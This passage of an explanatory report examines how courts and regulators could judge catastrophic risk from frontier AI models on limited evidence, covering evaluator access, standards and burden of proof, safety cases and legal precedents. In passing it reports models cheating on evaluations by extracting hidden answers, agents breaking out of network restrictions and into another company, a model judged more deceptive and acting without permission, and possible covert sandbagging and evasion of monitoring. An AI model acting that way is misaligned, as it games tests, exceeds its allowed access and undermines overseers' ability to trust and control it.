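# Judging future catastrophic risk from AI models on incomplete evidence

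## What is being judged, and who can see the evidence?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies build them, and several of these companies' leaders have warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe. In 2026, the question of whether such models are too dangerous to train or release reached the courts. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. On 12 November, a coalition of nonprofits sued five developers to block further development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

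A judge or official deciding that question needs to know how a model behaves under test, and the developer holds most of the test results. Even an outside evaluator with special access can pass on only part of what it learns. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) openly gives the group's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so a judge who reads the published version has few ways to test METR's expert opinion. Sam McCandlish, a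 co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### The object of the judgement

The set of models that count as frontier changes as capabilities rise. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. They prefer capability to computing power because it bears more directly on risk. California's 2025 frontier AI statute, SB 53, instead uses the computing power spent on training. A model that meets the California definition therefore meets it permanently, but it can stop being frontier under the first definition when competitors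 improve.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or loss of control over AI systems, but definitions differ on how large. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, since replaced, set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. SB 53 sets it at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that Anthropic had not rigorously justified its numbers, and that "directly caused" left out harm from several models acting together or through a long chain of events. Her objection matters in court, where a claim can fail on the definition before anyone considers the evidence.

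Lawyers use the term prospective harm for harm that somebody must judge before it happens. Nobody can observe its probability directly. Kasirzadeh compares the task to estimating the risk that an offender will commit another crime, which an assessor infers from visible evidence such as a criminal record. For an AI model, the visible evidence is its test scores, the results of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and the setting in which people will use it. These indicators may not track the danger at all, and a second assessor might not reach the same result.

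The judgment also depends on which question is asked, because the same evidence can give different answers about whether a model is dangerous and whether it has crossed a threshold set by its developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

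That evidence includes evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Each test produces a raw transcript, a step-by-step record of what the model wrote and did, which may include its chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Developers publish a report with the model, called a system card, that summarizes their results and describes the model's safeguards. Their internal training records document how they made the model. These records cover the computing power, data, and training environments used, and include logs and checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training.

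A summary can omit much of what a transcript shows. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it tried to estimate how long a software task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if the cheating attempts were excluded, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. A reader given only one of the three figures cannot tell how much it depends on the scoring, or check which attempts were cheating without the transcripts.

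### Admissibility, weight, standard and burden

In everyday talk about "proof", people conflate four questions that courts treat separately. Suppose a landlord wants to keep £300 of a rental deposit for a stained carpet, and an adjudicator has to decide. All four questions arise in this dispute.

*Admissibility* concerns whether the adjudicator may consider a piece of evidence. If the rules set a deadline for photographs, one that arrives a week late is excluded, however clear it is. *Weight* is how much a piece of evidence counts once admitted. A dated photograph from the day the tenant moved in counts for more than an undated one. The *standard of proof* is how sure the adjudicator must be before acting. "More likely than not" is enough in most civil disputes, but a criminal court could convict the tenant of deliberate damage only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The *burden of proof*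 determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It normally falls on the landlord in this kind of dispute, so if nobody can tell whether the stain was there before, the tenant gets the £300 back.

The same questions arise over METR's redacted report. A court would first have to decide whether it may hear a conclusion whose basis it cannot examine. If so, it would have to consider the redactions when deciding how much weight to give the conclusion. Regulators and expert panels usually have looser rules of admissibility than courts, so their question is mostly one of weight.

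Applying a standard of proof to a claim about risk takes extra care, because the claim already contains a probability. A judge might be nearly certain that a model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, or unsure whether the chance is 1% or 20%. The standard governs how sure the judge must be of the claim, but the statute or legal doctrine has to settle how large a chance is too large.

The burden of proof is much harder to meet for the side that lacks the documents. A plaintiff who must prove danger can lose because only the developer has the necessary records. Kasirzadeh suggests reversing the burden for the most capable models, so that developers would have to show safety before they proceed. That would put the burden on the party with the evidence, but developers would have to prove the absence of danger with tests that, by her own account, cannot cover every possible misuse.

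### Who sees what

The table shows who could usually see the evidence in late November 2026 for closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the models' numerical parameters. "Voluntary" means that the developer could lawfully refuse access.

| Evidence | Developer | Contracted evaluator | Government institute | Regulator | Court | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | All | From its own tests; some internal ones (voluntary) | From its own tests (voluntary) | On demand in the EU; seldom elsewhere | If a party files them or must disclose them | Selected excerpts (voluntary) |
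| Full evaluation results | All | Often, in part (voluntary) | Its own, plus what the developer shares (voluntary) | On demand in the EU; summaries in California | If a party files them or must disclose them | No |
| Model access with safeguards off | Yes | Sometimes (voluntary) | Sometimes (voluntary) | Possible under EU testing powers; seldom elsewhere | Only by special order, in practice through an expert | No |
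| Training records | All | Some, under the newest agreements (voluntary) | No routine access | On demand in the EU; seldom elsewhere | If a party files them or must disclose them | Fragments (voluntary) |
| Published summaries | Writes them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once a party files them | Yes; California requires some |

Only regulators and courts can compel access to evidence. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself, under enforcement powers that took effect in August 2026. California's SB 53 relies mainly on reports that developers write themselves. A court depends on what the parties file and on discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. Legal privilege and trade-secret protections limit that exchange, and the court may have to rule on a request for a preliminary injunction,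 an order that applies before trial, while discovery is still incomplete.

Government institutes test models by agreement with developers. Brundage and colleagues credit pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

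The contracted evaluator's position changed most during 2026. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). OpenAI, however, says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. Both accounts can be true, because each evaluator worked under its own contract. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms of such contracts and that developers can shape the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose graded levels of assurance so that readers know how much an audit relied on the company's word.

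Companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shared their most capable internal models and raw chains of thought with METR, and each approved what non-public information METR could disclose. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, raw chains of thought and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, but kept a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reported no change to its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

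In October Anthropic went further, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

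OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data among the material on offer, but each assessor gets only what its assignment requires. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI often approves the members of the teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

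Developers' consent also affects which models outsiders examine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers took part in 12 of them. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on companies for access and for free use of their models.

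The public can see the system cards and whatever evaluators are allowed to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company withholds the rest because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, including facts about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are real, but the commercially sensitive information includes much of what an outsider would need to check a claim about how dangerous the next model will be.

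### Why past frequencies do not settle the matter

Insurers can price a driver's risk from millions of earlier accidents, but no AI catastrophe has occurred, so there are no comparable events to count. A clean record still provides a little information. By a standard statistical rule, if an event has not occurred in *n* independent and comparable trials, the data rule out, at 95% confidence, only probabilities above roughly 3/*n*. Thirty frontier models without a catastrophe would be consistent with a risk of nearly 10% per model. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 models without a catastrophe.

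Even that calculation makes the record look better than it is, because the trials are not comparable. The Indian Express reported that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026. Each new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust a model or the software around it. Courts move much more slowly, so by the time of a hearing, the model in the pleadings may no longer be the relevant one.

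People can count smaller incidents. California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges 80 that showed a "loss of control". But estimating the probability of mass deaths from such a count requires an argument connecting the two, and the count can make the risk look higher or lower than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR because it showed that OpenAI could catch such conduct. A sharp drop in visible misbehaviour among later models could worry METR more, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

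The usual remedy for thin data is to wait for better statistics. In most fields a court can do this because, if the harm comes, the victims sue and the defendant pays. But damages cannot repair mass deaths or restore lost control over an AI system. An order that wrongly stops a harmless model also loses income and delays useful applications, but a judge can lift it.

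## How sure must a decision-maker be, and who has to prove what?

How sure a decision-maker needs to be depends on how much worse it would be to let a dangerous model proceed than to halt a harmless one. Courts already compare errors this way in ordinary cases to set different standards of proof.

### The ladder of standards

American law has five main standards of proof. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

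| Standard of proof | What it is enough for |
|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search warrant |
| More likely than not | Victory in most civil cases |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending a parent's legal rights over a child |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction |

Only "more likely than not" has an agreed number, which is anything above 50%. Judges generally decline to put percentages on the other standards. Weaker standards are enough for steps that are brief or help to gather evidence, while stronger ones protect people from losses that a court cannot easily reverse. Decisions about AI could follow the same pattern. A well-founded suspicion might be enough to make a developer hand over test transcripts, but not to ban a model permanently. Some developers take precautions on an even weaker finding, that they "cannot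 rule out" a dangerous capability.

A 50% threshold makes sense when both mistakes would be equally bad. In the rental deposit dispute, a wrong decision costs either the tenant or the landlord £300, so the adjudicator minimises the expected loss by accepting the more probable account.

Let *A* be the harm from acting unnecessarily, and *B* the harm from failing to act when action was needed. If the claim is true with probability *p*, acting is the better choice when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which means when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*). If *A* and *B* are equal, this threshold is one half. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read this as saying that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction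 is 10/11, or about 91%.

### How small a chance is enough?

With a catastrophe, the costs are very unequal. Let *p* now be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the expected loss that acting would avert, and *C* the cost of acting. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting costs *C* and leaves an expected loss of (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

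*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose that halting a training run would cost $10 billion, that the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and that a halt would remove half of the risk. Then *r* × *L* is $5 trillion, and the threshold is $10 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 0.2%. A 1% risk, five times the threshold, would justify the halt, but a 0.1% risk would not. These round numbers are for illustration and are not estimates for a real model.

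The deposit dispute follows the same rule with different costs. A needless halt wastes $10 billion. Failing to halt when the catastrophe is coming loses $5 trillion on average but saves the $10 billion, so the net loss is 499 times as large. A judge who required a probability above 50% would be treating these two mistakes as equally bad.

The threshold is sensitive to every input, including *r*, which is easy to overlook. An order against one company averts little if its rivals carry on. If *r* is 5% instead of 50%, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 2%. OpenAI made a related point when Florida asked for its order, saying it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This argument suits a defendant, but any order that binds a single developer does have this weakness. The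 cost of acting, *C*, should also include delayed benefits, such as medical research that the model would have sped up. The loss must also be very large to justify a halt. At $1 billion, the amount of damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53, no probability would justify a $10 billion halt on financial grounds alone.

A court could keep the civil standard of proof and still act on a small risk by asking whether the risk is more likely than not to exceed a threshold of 0.2%. But this test can give the wrong answer when the evidence is limited. A judge might be 60% confident that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and 40% confident that it is 5%. The risk is probably below the threshold, so the plaintiff loses. Yet the judge's average estimate is 2.06%, about ten times the threshold. Under the civil standard, the judge disregards the less likely possibility, even though it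 accounts for most of the expected harm.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

One objection is that the formula could justify almost anything. If the imagined loss rises from $10 trillion to $10,000 trillion, the threshold falls to two in a million, and few judges could confidently say that a risk is smaller than that. A plaintiff could always win by describing a larger loss. A developer could respond by claiming that the halted model would have prevented an even deadlier pandemic. Judges have faced such claims before, for example from opponents of a particle collider who feared that it would destroy the Earth.

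The usual reply is that whoever asks for action must first show a credible mechanism, meaning a chain of steps from the model to the harm, each of which evidence could support or undermine. For a biological attack, the model would have to give a novice correct instructions, the novice would have to obtain the materials and carry out the work, and existing defences would have to fail. Testers can examine the first step directly. The bare claim that an advanced model might end civilization in some unforeseen way offers nothing to test, and neither does the developer's hypothetical pandemic. The drawback of this requirement is that a new kind of technology may fail in ways that nobody has described in advance.

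Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are "not meaningful" because no past data exist to calibrate them (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). Tokson disagrees in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He divides the risk of extinction into three parts: that developers build AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that humanity then dies out. Each part has imperfect precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go, an AI system trained to sort data learned to delete it all, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. Multiplying the estimates for the three parts gives an overall probability.

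Tokson is right that a novel event can have familiar parts, but multiplying rough guesses also multiplies their errors. Suppose the three estimates are 50%, 20% and 10%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. The product is 1%. If each estimate could be half or double the true value, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.125% to 8%, a range that includes a threshold of 0.2%. Breaking the risk into parts helps a judge see where the disagreement lies, but it may not settle whether to act.

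Tokson also defends "maximin", a rule that does not need a precise probability. Policymakers choose the option with the best worst-case outcome, provided that the risk of catastrophe is nontrivial and nobody can measure it well. But "nontrivial" is itself a threshold, even though it has no number. Maximin also ignores how much would be lost by taking the precaution. Tokson accepts that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers estimated that the lost innovation outweighed AI's harms, and that comparison brings back most of the formula. His case is therefore strongest for measures that sacrifice fairly little, such as the basic safety requirements he supported in California in 2024.

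### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Those requirements were in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, saying California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published the same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". According to Casper and colleagues, they also called for a registry, incident reporting, monitoring, research on the risks, and a plan for matching policy responses to different conditions.

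Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". The marginal risk is what AI adds to dangers that would exist anyway, so *p* in the formula would be the increase in probability due to the model. This is a sensible correction for misuse, since a model adds little if an attacker can find the same instructions with a search engine. It makes much less difference for loss of control, a risk that would not exist without AI. Casado also complained that the debate still relied on hypotheticals. That was a fairer description in 2024 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, though nobody has yet observed a catastrophe.

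Casper and colleagues argue that setting the standard of evidence too high leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because the available evidence is a skewed sample. Developers choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure. And a long run of success can hide a serious fault, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before the 1986 disaster. Governments that wait for better evidence before requiring any disclosure may never get that evidence.

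Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with earlier ones about tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. They place both statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress against SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which.

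The comparison shows that an industry can use demands for more research to delay regulation, but it does not show how often early warnings turn out to be right, because it leaves out the false alarms. By 1965, doctors already had large studies of smokers who had fallen ill, so tobacco is a better example of people rejecting evidence than of governments acting without it. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the seventeen authors had company affiliations that the Bommasani article did not disclose. That is a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

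The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can legitimately justify postponing substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as registration and risk reports, quickly, because these rules are cheap and produce the missing evidence.

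The formula supports this distinction. A reporting duty that costs $10 million would be worthwhile at a risk of 0.1%, even if it averted only a thousandth of a $10 trillion loss. Bommasani and colleagues could accept such a duty without contradiction, since they reserve their high standard for highly committal policy. The main disagreement is about expensive restrictions, such as halting a training run, and Casper and colleagues do not say how much evidence would be enough to justify them.

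One compromise is to agree in advance on what would trigger action. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments that require a developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to ensure that consumers could not easily get that help. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. But somebody still has to decide what standard of proof to apply and whether the model has reached the trigger.

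By 2026 some participants had changed their positions. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws creating a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. On the same day OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting. It said a recent jump in capabilities had led it to support some California bills it had previously declined to endorse. Advocates of a high evidentiary standard can say that policy changed once the evidence arrived. Casper and colleagues could reply that much of that evidence came from incidents that earlier process rules might have revealed sooner. Federal resistance remained strong. President Trump told the United Nations that month that he would not "stifle growth", according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as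 much as necessary’*.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Who has to supply proof can matter as much as how much proof is required. In a lawsuit the plaintiff normally has to prove the danger, but for some products the law puts the burden on the company. A drug company, for instance, must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Requiring a safety case would similarly put the burden on AI developers.

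*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers developed safety cases for safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to cover development too, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore does not have to prove that nothing can go wrong, but somebody has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable.

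Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to continue a training run in which a model practises hacking. Its *claim* is that the model cannot reach the open internet during the run. Its *argument* is that the model works inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), the surrounding machines have no outside connection, and staff will stop the run if the model tries to escape. The *evidence* consists of the network settings, records of other strong models' attempts to break out, and the time staff took to respond to practice alarms. A reviewer then looks for a *rebuttal*. She might notice that the model can use a cache of saved web pages, and that the server holding the cache is still connected to the internet. The developer then has to fix this and test again, make a narrower claim, or stop the run.

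If the reviewer cannot tell whether the cache is secure, the developer loses, but in a lawsuit over the run the plaintiff would lose on the same evidence. A clean record would not help the developer much, since ruling out a risk above 0.2% would take about 1,500 comparable runs without a catastrophe. So the developer has to rely on evidence about how the model and its safeguards work.

OpenAI endorsed part of this approach on 28 September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI said the documentation would ideally amount to a full safety case, but it called this an "aspirational north star", and its immediate proposal did not require one. The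 proposal also covered only this stage of training, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing safety cases as a process the company had introduced. It said that a model needed a safety review to advance from research to internal use and then to public release.

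Sam Altman had used stronger language at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He said that developers should not train models unless they could make an "extremely strong case" that people would keep control of them, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. The second test is stricter, because it would forbid training whenever any doubt remained, even if the case for human control was extremely strong. At the same meeting, Altman warned the industry against accepting "too much" technological risk, which implies that some amount is tolerable. A court holding OpenAI to his words would first have to decide which test he meant.

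### Who would judge the case?

Under OpenAI's guidelines, most reviewers work for OpenAI. A colleague outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. The board's safety committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. These details come from 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The arrangement gives safety staff more power than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal advisory group makes recommendations that leadership can reject.

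Other developers have relied on internal review. Under its policy in 2025, Anthropic promised to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels, and to send high-risk cases to its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. Google DeepMind used its own safety councils.

Internal reviewers know the system best, but their employer does not bear the full cost of a mistake. Shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, however large the catastrophe. If the company bears the whole $10 billion cost of a halt, and the halt still removes half of the risk, its threshold for acting is 2%, ten times higher than society's. thezvi writes that some expected damage from training might be acceptable if OpenAI could pay for all of it and did, but not if the damage could be unlimited.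 He would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. Kasirzadeh has called for mechanisms to hold developers accountable when they wrongly classify a dangerous model as safe. An outside reviewer with a veto would address the problem more directly, but OpenAI's guidelines give auditors access but no veto.

### Can anyone yet make a case that holds?

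OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. thezvi thinks that no one knows how to make a safety case for AI, and that even all the measures OpenAI lists would not be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He particularly worries about listing risks and answering them one by one, since the list may leave out the risk that matters.

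How well a developer can support a safety case depends on what the case claims. A developer can test whether a particular sandbox keeps a particular model off the internet, although even that is difficult. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, in August the company restarted a large training run that it had held back while setting higher safety and security requirements. Within a month it had paused training of its most capable models, because an agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A safety case that claimed complete isolation for that agent would have been wrong.

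The claim Altman had in mind, that people will keep control of a model, is much harder to support. It depends partly on alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend, and OpenAI said in November that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Transformer reported that OpenAI admits in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it would probably fail to catch the model if it covertly sandbagged, meaning deliberately performed badly on a test. The card also has extensive results suggesting that Astra is better aligned than earlier models. A reviewer would have to explain why those results are trustworthy if the model could have distorted them unnoticed.

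It is easier to show that a model is not ready than to show that it is. In September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company did not need a complete theory of AI safety to decide this. But Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. It is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

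OpenAI has since proposed shared rules that would require all leading developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), published on 1 December. The proposal did not say where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check. Until somebody settles both, a developer can have the burden of proof without any agreed way to judge whether it has met it.

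## How have courts judged dangers that nobody could test?

Judges have often had to rule on a feared harm before anyone agreed how to measure it. In the 1970s American courts approved action against suspected causes of cancer and lead poisoning, although nobody had shown that the harm was more likely than not. The Supreme Court later asked for stronger evidence, and courts in the United States and Germany turned away people who feared that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. The wording of the law often mattered more than the size of the feared harm.

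### Asbestos in Lake Superior

Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste into Lake Superior every day. Duluth and other towns took their drinking water from the lake. The US government, three states and several environmental groups argued that the waste contained fibres like those of asbestos, which causes cancer in workers who inhale it. In April 1974 a trial judge ordered the company to stop the discharges at once, which meant closing the plant. The company appealed, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, decided the case in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975).

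More than 100 witnesses had testified over the 139-day trial, but nobody had measured the harm in question. Asbestos workers died of cancer at three to four times the expected rate, but they had breathed heavy factory dust. Nobody knew how many fibres the people of Silver Bay were breathing, or whether swallowing fibres did any harm. One expert calculated that a Duluth resident would swallow about two-thirds as many fibres over 18 years as an asbestos worker swallowed in four years. He had assumed a concentration twice the average that the trial court found. The company's expert made other assumptions and concluded that people would have to drink water containing several hundred million fibres per litre for 60 years to match a worker's exposure.

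The trial court had also commissioned its own study. Researchers compared tissue from people who had died in Duluth after drinking the water for at least 15 years with tissue from Houston, where the water was free of asbestos. They found almost no fibres that could have come from the plant. Before the results arrived, the plaintiffs' main medical witness had testified that such a finding would persuade him there was no danger so far. Afterwards, the plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small to settle the matter. The appeals judges thought the study was strong evidence against an emergency but did not prove the water safe. A court could treat a reassuring AI evaluation the same way, and could ask experts to commit before the test to what each result would mean.

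Arnold Brown, the main court-appointed expert, said that as a scientist he could not predict that anyone would get cancer, but as a physician he thought a known human carcinogen should not be in the drinking water. The judges also accepted that harm was not "more likely than not", but they weighed its probability together with its consequences and decided that the risk justified an injunction. They let the plant keep running and gave Reserve a reasonable time to move its waste disposal to land or shut down. They required it to start reducing its air emissions immediately, because the evidence of danger from the air was stronger. The company had proposed a land site that would cost about $243 million. An immediate shutdown would have stopped 12% of the nation's iron ore production, according to Resources' *Compromise on taconite*.

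Studies that began in 1973 never confirmed a serious threat from the water, according to a reference article from EBSCO. The order could still have been justified. If a court acts on risks of 10%, the precaution will turn out to be unnecessary nine times out of ten, and it can still be worth taking.

Congress gave the judges most of their authority to act on such a risk. A federal water pollution law covered discharges "endangering the health or welfare of persons", and the Eighth Circuit read "endangering" to include potential harm. The court declined to rely on the federal common law of nuisance, a judge-made doctrine against activities that harm the public. So a plaintiff who sues an AI developer under a similarly general doctrine cannot assume that the same low standard applies.

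### Lead in gasoline

The D.C. Circuit considered the same word in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline, over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The companies did not seriously dispute that lead is poisonous in high concentrations, that the body absorbs it from the air, or that gasoline produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children took it in by eating old paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell where it came from, so the EPA could not show how much harm gasoline did on its own.

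The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The manufacturers said this required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. A three-judge panel agreed with them, two to one, reasoning that the best proof of future harm is harm that has already happened. The full court then reversed the decision, five to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that danger combines probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can also endanger the public. The formula in the previous section expresses the same reasoning in numbers. Wright added that an agency that waits for certainty can often act only after the damage is done.

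The decision helps a plaintiff less than it first appears to. Wright was reviewing a regulator's judgement and asked only whether it had a rational basis, but a judge asked for an injunction has to assess the danger herself. He also deferred to the EPA's reading of the statute, which American courts stopped doing in 2024, though he thought that reading was the natural one anyway. Finally, he noted that another section of the same act required an actual "adverse effect" on health, so Congress had chosen the more cautious test for fuel additives and could choose differently elsewhere.

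The two appeals courts also did not reach their views independently. The Eighth Circuit had taken its reading of "endangering" from Wright's dissent from the panel's decision. A year later Wright, now writing for the majority, cited the Eighth Circuit in support.

### Significant risk and likely harm

In 1980 the Supreme Court required more proof from regulators in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, known as the Benzene decision. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the workplace limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency had evidence of cancer mainly from much higher exposures, and it assumed that no level was safe. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that the agency first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant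 risk under the old limit.

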